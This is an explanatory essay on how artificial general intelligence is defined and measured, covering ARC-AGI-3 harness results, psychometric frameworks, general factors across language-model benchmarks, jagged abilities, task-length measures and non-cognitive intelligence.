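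The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a middling human among those who finished a level took h moves and the AI took a moves, the AI's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and credit for beating the human is capped.

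| Model | Test set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch version, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, runs the tests.

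### Two scores for the same model

The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between turns and compress long histories (*compaction*). ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as tests of different things and reports their results separately.

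OpenAI had complained about the original set-up before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. On the leaderboard, no leading model had got past that game's first level.

OpenAI has a point, since a person playing these games doesn't lose her train of thought after every move. The two settings also aren't tailored to ARC games, unlike a harness that *ARC-AGI-3* describes. Researchers at Duke built it around a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The 99.9% is therefore probably the better estimate of what Astra can do, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. Many reports, including TNW's by its own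 admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness.

A model that finished every level but used about 26% more moves than the human would score roughly the same as Astra's 62.7%, so that score doesn't mean Astra failed a third of the games.

OpenAI presented the result as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but ARC Prize declined to. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra on OpenAI's launch page as a "meaningful step change". However, the foundation said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

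*ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People finish most of the games in its benchmark in a few minutes, so a near-perfect score shows efficient learning of small games. It is only indirect evidence about learning a trade, which takes years.

The score also leaves out some of the resources in Chollet's definition. It counts moves, but not the computation a model uses between them or the enormous amount of data it trained on. New games make that data less useful, but not irrelevant.

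Another objection is that Chollet defines only one part of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficient learning. An old judge, for example, may be slow to learn new software but still be exceptionally wise. The same speaker accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. Even if Chollet's definition leaves out wisdom, it can still distinguish narrow systems from general ones because it identifies what the crammer lacks.

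### Performance crossed with breadth

Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Either kind can be at any of these levels:

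| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue as a narrow system at level 4 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as a general system at level 1. They found no general system at level 2 or above.

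A general system's level depends on its performance at most tasks, which makes the crammer hard to classify. It can't learn new skills, which a general system should be able to do, but it does nearly everything else superbly. *Levels of AGI* doesn't fix a set of tests, so a lenient evaluator could call the crammer a Virtuoso general system with one weakness, and a strict evaluator could just as reasonably call it narrow.

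Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework makes such a gap easier to see. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, and proposes testing AI systems and a broad sample of adults on the same tasks for each one. This would produce a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses rather than a single level. The crammer's profile would be high in almost every faculty but low in learning. The framework proposes how to measure models but doesn't rank them, so it has no results to compare with the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

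Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call the definition in *Levels of AGI* infeasible. They argue that no system with finite resources can perform at a high level across so wide a range of tasks, as opposed to learning each one when it needs to. Their table of definitions also credits Morris and colleagues with OpenAI's wording, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The levels are less demanding than that, since a Competent system needs only to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. No single person can do even this, because nobody is a passable accountant, chemist, lawyer and translator all at once. But language models can already do many of these tasks, so it seems rash to rule out a Competent system in principle.

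### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

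| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores no longer describe the best systems, but they show how any total can hide a missing ability. GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score without gaining a point for storing new memories, an ability tested with questions such as what was on yesterday's shopping list. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia.

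The total stays high because it is a plain average, in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and it recomputes the scores with an exponent that controls how far strengths can compensate. A standard formula of this kind, for ability scores x₁ to x₁₀ in percent, is

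M(p) = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards zero, low scores pull the result down further, until a single zero wipes out everything else. Two imaginary systems with the same ordinary average show the effect:

| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten abilities | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 81% | 0% |
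| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% |

The right-hand column is too harsh. A deaf professor might score zero for auditory processing, and it would be absurd for that to make her overall score zero. Even the ordinary average would hold her to 90%, short of "AGI" and the same score as a system that forgets everything it learns, because equal weights treat hearing and memory as interchangeable. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. That is good advice, because the profile would show that the professor lacks hearing and the system lacks memory.

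The crammer's score depends on exactly what it can't do. If it retains nothing new, it loses all 10 points for memory storage. If it can save facts in a file and look them up, but never gets better at a card game, it could still pass questions about shopping lists and last week's film. The item closest to its weakness is "adaptation", working out unstated rules from feedback, which is worth one point. It could therefore score 99%. On a strict reading that isn't AGI, but hardly anyone who saw the score would guess what the crammer couldn't do.

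Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like the file "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is using a very long working memory in place of lasting storage. The Provider Adapter, which compresses a long history so that the model can keep using it, looks like an example of this. It evidently works for games that last a few minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such methods to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks, and ARC-AGI-3 can't test that.

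### The claim that machines already qualify

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current AI systems already have general intelligence, judging by the standards we apply to other people. We credit a stranger with general intelligence after a conversation and some evidence of competence, without asking her to be an expert in every field or free of silly mistakes. They say that systems that converse fluently, solve hard mathematical problems and write working programs meet the same standards, and that requiring more of a machine would mean applying a test most people would fail.

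*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes what looks like the same comparison but reaches the opposite result. It finds that the psychometric definition doesn't support a strong claim that today's systems match a well-educated adult, because the definition requires parity across the full range of abilities and the systems' abilities are uneven. Chen and colleagues ask whether a system has done enough to earn the description, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether anything is missing, so GPT-5 could pass the first test and fail the second.

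Human cases give Chen and colleagues some support. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests, and nobody thought of him as narrowly intelligent. He could learn new skills, though. Over several days he got better at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

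The *Nature* argument is weakest where it reasons from people to machines, because abilities that tend to occur together in people need not do so in machines. The crammer would hold a good conversation and write working programs, and we would credit it with general intelligence until the card game showed otherwise. The argument makes a good case that current systems are broader than the word "narrow" allows, but it can't by itself show that they learn new things as people do. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which came out later that year, are better evidence for that part of the claim.

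### The claim that nobody is general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general either, so "human-level general intelligence" is a confused goal. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, and we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet programs that aren't hard to write beat him easily, so he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

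Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The word "general" is still useful even though people can do only a small fraction of all possible tasks. A general practitioner can't treat every disease, but patients still know how she differs from a heart surgeon. If generality is a matter of degree, people are much more general than Deep Blue and much less general than Legg and Hutter's ideal agent.

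Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. *Universal Intelligence* had answered this argument in 2007. The theorem applies when every problem counts equally, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight.

Goldfeder and colleagues' more practical argument is about resources. If a system spreads a fixed amount of effort over more tasks, each task gets less, so a specialist should perform better. Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. But the argument assumes that tasks compete for effort, when effort spent on one task can also help with another. In translation, general-purpose models overtook systems that could only translate. Goldfeder's group accepts that learning several tasks together can help when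 the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they don't. How far specialists will keep their lead is therefore an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between protein prediction and language tasks.

They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the capacity to learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, so the crammer would score zero. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to the word "general" and to using human performance as the yardstick.

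### Measuring generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would keep "general" and drop "intelligence". They show that models' rankings on ARC-AGI differ from their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, so a test of "intelligence" may be a poor guide to which model people find useful. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks:

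E(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how often each task comes up. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar form, but it weights each environment by its simplicity, whereas Dhar and colleagues let evaluators choose Q.

An average can hide a lot, as the ten-part score showed, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, based on how a model's success falls as tasks get harder. They measure generality as 1 divided by the spread of the model's successes along the scale of difficulty. The spread is small for a model that does all the easy tasks and fails all the harder ones, and large for one with scattered successes, including some on very hard tasks.

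This second measure can mislead when used alone. Suppose one model passes every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another passes every task up to difficulty 4. Under the paper's formula, the weaker model has one-eighth of the spread and so scores as eight times more general, even though the stronger model passes all the same tasks and harder ones. The measure makes sense only for comparing models of roughly equal ability.

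The crammer's average depends entirely on Q. If the evaluators draw all their tasks from the company's list, it gets a perfect score. If they draw half from elsewhere, and it fails all of those, it gets 50%. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample at the time of testing, but a representative sample of today's office work might contain very few tasks that aren't on the company's list. The evaluators could address this by drawing part of Q from tasks invented after the company finished training the system, which is roughly what ARC Prize attempts with its private games.

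## Whether abilities rise together in AI systems

Evaluators can test a system on only a small sample of the tasks they care about, so they have to hope its scores indicate how it would do on the rest. This works fairly well with people. For more than a century, psychologists have measured how strongly mental abilities correlate, and researchers have recently begun to apply the same methods to language models.

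### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and later researchers found the same pattern in many countries. The usual measure of this pattern is the correlation, which is 1 when scores on two tests rise and fall in exact step and 0 when they show no such relation. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. One test is therefore a useful but rough guide to another. At that level of correlation, vocabulary scores would account for only about a quarter of the variation in scores on spatial puzzles.

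The *general factor*, often written *g*, is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, typically 40% to 50% in people. Different sets of tests yield almost the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95 according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The general factor also helps predict school results, job performance and health.

Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. In a newer theory, abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well picks up more knowledge. Any of these could produce the correlations, so finding a general factor doesn't show that one general ability causes them.

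### How factor analysis finds one

An analyst starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each test, and puts every column on the same scale by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its spread. The simplest model then treats each score as

z = λ × g + e

- **z** is the person's score on the test, after this rescaling.
- **g** is the person's position on the general factor.
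- **λ** is the test's *loading*, which measures how strongly scores on it depend on g.
- **e** is everything else that affected the score, such as a special skill or a bad night's sleep.

If this model is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. The software searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the observed correlations. If three mathematics tests, for example, correlate with each other more strongly than their loadings on g imply, the analyst adds another factor for mathematics. The share of the variation that g accounts for is the average of the squared loadings on g.

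Some studies use a related method, *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. The share captured by this sum, called the first component, depends partly on the number of tests. Even if five tests were completely uncorrelated, the first component would capture at least a fifth of the variation, so a high percentage from a few tests is weaker evidence that abilities rise together than the same percentage from twenty.

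### A strong factor in language models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers put models in the rows of the table and benchmarks in the columns. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their 12 tests covered commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and academic knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, more than it does in people.

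Part of that difference comes from the tests. Benchmarks often have hundreds of questions and models don't get tired, so benchmark scores contain less of the random error that weakens correlations between human tests. Among the tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human test battery, and none measured spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence".

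Other early work found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes another approach from 2024, the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan and colleagues. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size. Ruan and colleagues instead predicted its performance on new tasks from a few principal components of its benchmark scores. If such predictions are accurate, a few benchmarks can stand in for many others.

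Studies from 2026 also find a dominant first dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models from a public leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers 39 models, but only 19 have scores on all five of its main benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
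| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The 90% figure deserves the least weight because it comes from few models and few tests. But all three figures are above the human range, and a model's score on one common benchmark seems to predict its scores on others better than a person's score on one test predicts their scores on others.

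### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this pattern to compare models that have taken different tests. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- **C** is the model's capability, the number that Epoch publishes.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty.
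- **α** measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model 2 units above that point should score 88%, and a model 1 unit below it should score 27%. Epoch's software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the available scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

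The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later, on a new scale, 150. It therefore makes no sense to call a model 10% more capable because its ECI is 10% higher. Even the relative sizes of the gaps between models depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness.

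The index also relies on one number per model being enough. Greg Burnham checked this for Epoch in 2025 with a principal component analysis and found two components. He called his article *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness* because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the second component. Relative to their general capability, they were strong at *agentic* tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and weak at mathematics and images. The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed a rival method, say Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. A wider set of tests might well have revealed more components.

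### Why the scores correlate

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, which would produce positive correlations between benchmark scores even if abilities were unrelated among models of the same age. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests this by estimating how each benchmark's scores rise with release date, removing that trend, and analysing the remaining variation. The first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%, so general progress over time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

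Model size, usually measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), is a more serious rival explanation. Kearns examined 4,395 models on 19 language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict. He argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size, and it disappeared when he included size in his own statistical model.

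His evidence shows that size is an important cause, but not the only one. The correlation that remains, 0.48, is about as high as the average between human tests. His model that includes size does better than the one without it on two measures that penalise complexity, but slightly worse on the other measures of fit he reports. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between number of parameters and the general factor, which leaves about 70% of the variation in that factor unexplained. The amount of training data, which a parameter count leaves out, may explain some of the rest.

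Models also learn from much of the same text. If most developers train on the same websites and books, their models will tend to be good at whatever those sources cover well. The benchmarks also have a lot in common, like the written tests in the Metaculus bundles. In Kearns' data the highest correlation, 0.93, is between two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list of objects. The lowest, 0.11, is between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying in a logic puzzle.

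With so many models, Kearns could detect weaker dimensions that would not show up in a small sample, and his analysis suggested keeping five. Researchers have found one, two, three or five dimensions in language models, depending on which models and tests they used. The strong first dimension is a more stable result than the number of dimensions.

A correlation that comes from size or shared data is still useful for prediction. If larger models are better at both law and chemistry, a high score in law is a good reason to expect a high score in chemistry. The inference fails when a developer improves one ability in some other way. Training a small model intensively on mathematics could raise its mathematics score far above what one would expect from its other scores, much as engineers made computers better at chess without giving them any other skill.

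There are weak signs that this has started. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also analyses models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captures 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from the period when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as the paper acknowledges.

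The paper's other evidence of specialisation is less convincing than it looks. After the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. But when five tests depend about equally on the first component, removing it forces the average to about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The few correlations that stay positive are more informative. Performance on competition mathematics still correlates with performance on PhD-level science questions, and school arithmetic still correlates with writing code.

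### Jagged abilities

The close correlation between language models' abilities would surprise many people who use them. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes systems that do very well on hard problems but fail on easy ones. Researchers at Apple adapted a school exercise in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, adding that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Several models did much worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the original versions.

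This unevenness is called *jaggedness*. A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that people find similar or easier. Mitchell writes that in humans one skill can often predict similar skills, and that this is "not the case in the jagged landscape of AI". Models have improved since the kiwi experiment, and the best may no longer fail it, but newer tests reveal similar gaps.

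Haznitrama and colleagues found both a strong general factor and large gaps in one project. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to measure particular mental functions, and gave them to ten models from 2025. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The player opens boxes until they find the token, which then moves to a box that hasn't yet held it. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain it. The hard version has twelve boxes and two kinds of token.

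The models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember anything. Eleven people who got the same help averaged 0.98 out of 1, but several models scored close to zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score on one of the image versions rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same scene, so its main difficulty was working from the picture.

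The models also tended to do badly on different versions of the tests than people did. Only for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro was the order of difficulty roughly the same as for people. For the other eight models, it was unrelated to the human order or somewhat reversed. Still, a model's average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks. With only ten models, that figure is imprecise, but it suggests that models that were better overall also tended to do better on these tests, even though some did very badly on parts of them.

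### Three models and three tasks

Strong correlations and large gaps can exist together because a correlation ignores how high the scores are. Suppose evaluators get these results, with a typical person's scores for comparison:

| | Questions about contracts | Mathematics problems | Box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 2% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 4% |
| Model C | 90% | 90% | 6% |
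| Typical person | 70% | 60% | 98% |

Scores rise by 15 points on contracts, 20 on mathematics and 2 on box search from Model A to Model B, and by the same amounts from B to C. Every correlation between the three tasks is therefore 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variation among the models. But Model C, which easily beats the typical person at contracts and mathematics, fails 94% of the box searches, compared with 2% for that person.

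The first step of the analysis removes the gap, because the analyst subtracts each task's average and divides by its spread. Every column is then −1, 0, 1, and box search looks just like the other two tasks. The analysis also excludes the person. If the evaluators added her as a fourth row, the correlation between contracts and box search would drop from 1 to about −0.17.

An index like the ECI would not reveal the problem either. It would rate box search as very difficult and still give Model C a high capability score. The person would fit badly on the same scale, because no single score would predict that she does worse than Model C on the two "easy" benchmarks but almost perfectly on the "difficult" one.

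If all three models scored zero on box search, their scores would not vary and the task would drop out of the analysis. The ADeLe Team points out more generally that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all or none of the models in the sample have. This matters much more for AI systems, which developers replace every few months, than for people, whose range of abilities changes little between generations.

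The ADeLe Team also calls it inconsistent to believe that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. The table shows that a single statistical dimension, at least, is compatible with extreme jaggedness, because the dimension describes how the models differ from each other, while jaggedness, as used here, describes how each model differs from people.

The correlations support ranking models against each other. If a new model beats Model C at contracts, it will probably beat Model C at mathematics too, and perhaps at box search. A single benchmark can therefore be a good proxy when a company is choosing between models. It is a poor proxy for human-level breadth, because a model's lead over people on one task doesn't carry over to other tasks as its lead over other models does. Nearly all the thresholds in the AI Impacts surveys compare AI with people,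 so a general factor among models gives little reason to treat a forecast date for translation as a forecast for anything else.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") starts from the tasks instead of the differences between models. Its developers chose 18 abilities in advance, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. Experts helped write a scale for how much of each ability a task requires. A question might require a lot of chemistry knowledge but hardly any reasoning, or the reverse.

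Once every question has its 18 ratings, the researchers can profile a model by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of each ability. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they compare the question's demands with that profile. The profiles can show that every model lacks an ability, because the ratings describe the tasks rather than the models. In the example above, all three models would score low on whichever abilities box search demands.

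The ADeLe Team reports the accuracy of these predictions for 15 models as AUROC. This is the probability that, given two random questions, one the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The models' scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks the predictor had not encountered before.

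The drop is small, which suggests that the profiles contain information that carries over to new tasks. A single average score can't provide this information because it gives every question the same chance of success. However, these are the developers' own results, and the strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

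The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with the abilities the questions measured. The match was at most 40%, and it was zero for nine of the benchmarks. Benchmarks with different names may therefore measure much the same thing, which would help explain why their scores correlate so well.

### Longer tasks and whole projects

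Most of these results come from short questions, whereas jobs involve longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by their *time horizon*. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's original tasks were mainly in software, but time horizons can in principle be compared across very different kinds of work.

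The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time is a suitable measure of a task's difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but nobody would say Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. The essay also objects that METR's tasks all have precise instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks, so a model may do much better on them than on work where part of the problem is working out what a solution would look like.

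In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for several other domains. Horizons were growing exponentially in many of them, although one reader of the essay points out that the rate varied between domains. The lengths of the horizons varied far more than their growth rates. Horizons for using a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing as a person does, were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. If horizons double every six months, that gap represents about three years of progress.

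These figures are more than a year old, and the gap may have changed. Like the three-model table, they show that models were improving in all these domains but remained much weaker in one. A forecaster who knew only the software time horizon would have been roughly right about the direction of progress in computer use but badly wrong about how well models could already use computers.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development, and gave agents the same instructions and files. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, although leading models already scored high on many academic benchmarks.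 Agents have improved a good deal since then, so that figure is out of date.

Low scores on the index show that in 2025 a model's high scores on written questions were a poor guide to whether anyone would pay for its work. But a low score doesn't mean that an agent is narrower than a human, because each of the 240 projects came from a freelancer who specialised in that kind of work, and no single person could complete most of them.

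## The case that intelligence has non-cognitive parts

Most benchmarks for language models consist of questions that a person could answer at a desk. Some psychologists, roboticists and theologians think that such tests miss part of intelligence, however many subjects they cover. The argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence includes capacities other than reasoning and knowledge.
2. Surveys about AI, and tests of general intelligence in machines, measure only reasoning and knowledge.
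3. Scores for reasoning and knowledge don't predict the other capacities.
4. So the surveys and tests miss part of intelligence.

The argument needs the claim about prediction because a measure can leave something out and still be a good proxy for it. If everyone who reasoned well also had steady hands and a kind manner, and the same were true of machines, nobody would need to test hands or manners separately.

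### Four meanings of "non-cognitive"

People use "non-cognitive" for at least four kinds of capacity. A cabinetmaker needs all of them:

| Sense | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Controlling movement and handling objects | Planing a board by feel |
| Emotional and social | Recognising, understanding and managing feelings | Noticing that a customer dislikes the design but is too polite to admit it |
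| Motivational | Persistence, reliability and the wish to do a thing well | Redoing a joint that nobody will ever see |
| Aesthetic | Telling better work from worse | Seeing that the legs are too heavy for the top |

All of these capacities involve thought. The cabinetmaker, for example, has to infer from a pause or a glance that her customer is unhappy. Calling them non-cognitive means only that tests of reasoning and knowledge aren't designed to measure them.

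People often confuse the four senses. Economists who write about noncognitive skills usually mean traits such as persistence and reliability, while someone who says that chatbots lack non-cognitive intelligence may mean empathy or manual skill. A finding about persistence does not support a claim about either.

### Wider definitions of intelligence

David Wechsler, who devised some of the most widely used intelligence tests, thought such tests were incomplete. In a 1943 paper, "Nonintellective Factors in General Intelligence", he argued that traits such as drive help determine how intelligently people behave, and that psychologists wouldn't measure the whole of intelligence until they tested those traits too.

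Some of these traits may already affect ordinary IQ scores, because when nothing depends on a test, some people try hard and others don't. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2012) describes two possible consequences. If the people who try hard on such a test also try hard at school and at work, part of the apparent effect of intelligence on success is due to effort. If effort on the test is unrelated to a person's lasting traits, it only adds noise to the scores, and the data understate the effect of intelligence.

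A person's high IQ score is evidence of diligence as well as reasoning, because people who try hard on tests also tend to work hard at their jobs. That link applies to people, so a chatbot's high score on the same test isn't evidence of diligence.

The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner widened the definition much further in 1983. He defines an intelligence as any potential to process information that lets people solve problems or make products their culture values. His list now has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognising plants, animals and other classes of object). An athlete, a composer and a good salesman are all intelligent in different ways under this definition.

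In *Reframing the Mind*, Willingham objects that Gardner's criteria for an intelligence are too easy to meet, since a candidate has to satisfy only a majority of the eight. Humour and memory would both qualify. Willingham also offers to defend spelling and a sense of smell, and to split spatial intelligence into near and far. With all these changes, there would be 13 intelligences.

One of the criteria is that brain damage can remove the ability and spare others, and he also shows how this can mislead. Suppose mathematics depends on five mental processes, A to E, and spatial reasoning on B to F. Damage to A would harm mathematics and leave spatial reasoning intact, so the two would look like separate intelligences even though they share four of their five processes.

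In 1990, Peter Salovey and John Mayer made a more modest proposal. They defined *emotional intelligence* as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's feelings, tell them apart, and use that information to guide thought and action. This definition treats feelings as something to reason about, so researchers can write problems about them and score the answers. The best-known such test is the MSCEIT, which Salovey and Mayer developed with David Caruso.

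Other tests ask people to rate themselves. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* points out how easy it is to agree that one is "sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others". Self-ratings also overlap heavily with measures of personality and intelligence, and they stop predicting performance once researchers control for these. The article also reports growing doubts about the MSCEIT, so a score on any of these tests is a less certain guide to emotional intelligence than an arithmetic score is to arithmetic ability.

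### Bodies

In 1988 Hans Moravec described his paradox, that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. Rodney Brooks built a theory of intelligence on a similar observation. In essays from around 1990, he argued that AI researchers should have started with perception and movement instead of reasoning. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could perceive their surroundings and move around, and very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and act, and he built small robots that reacted directly to their surroundings.

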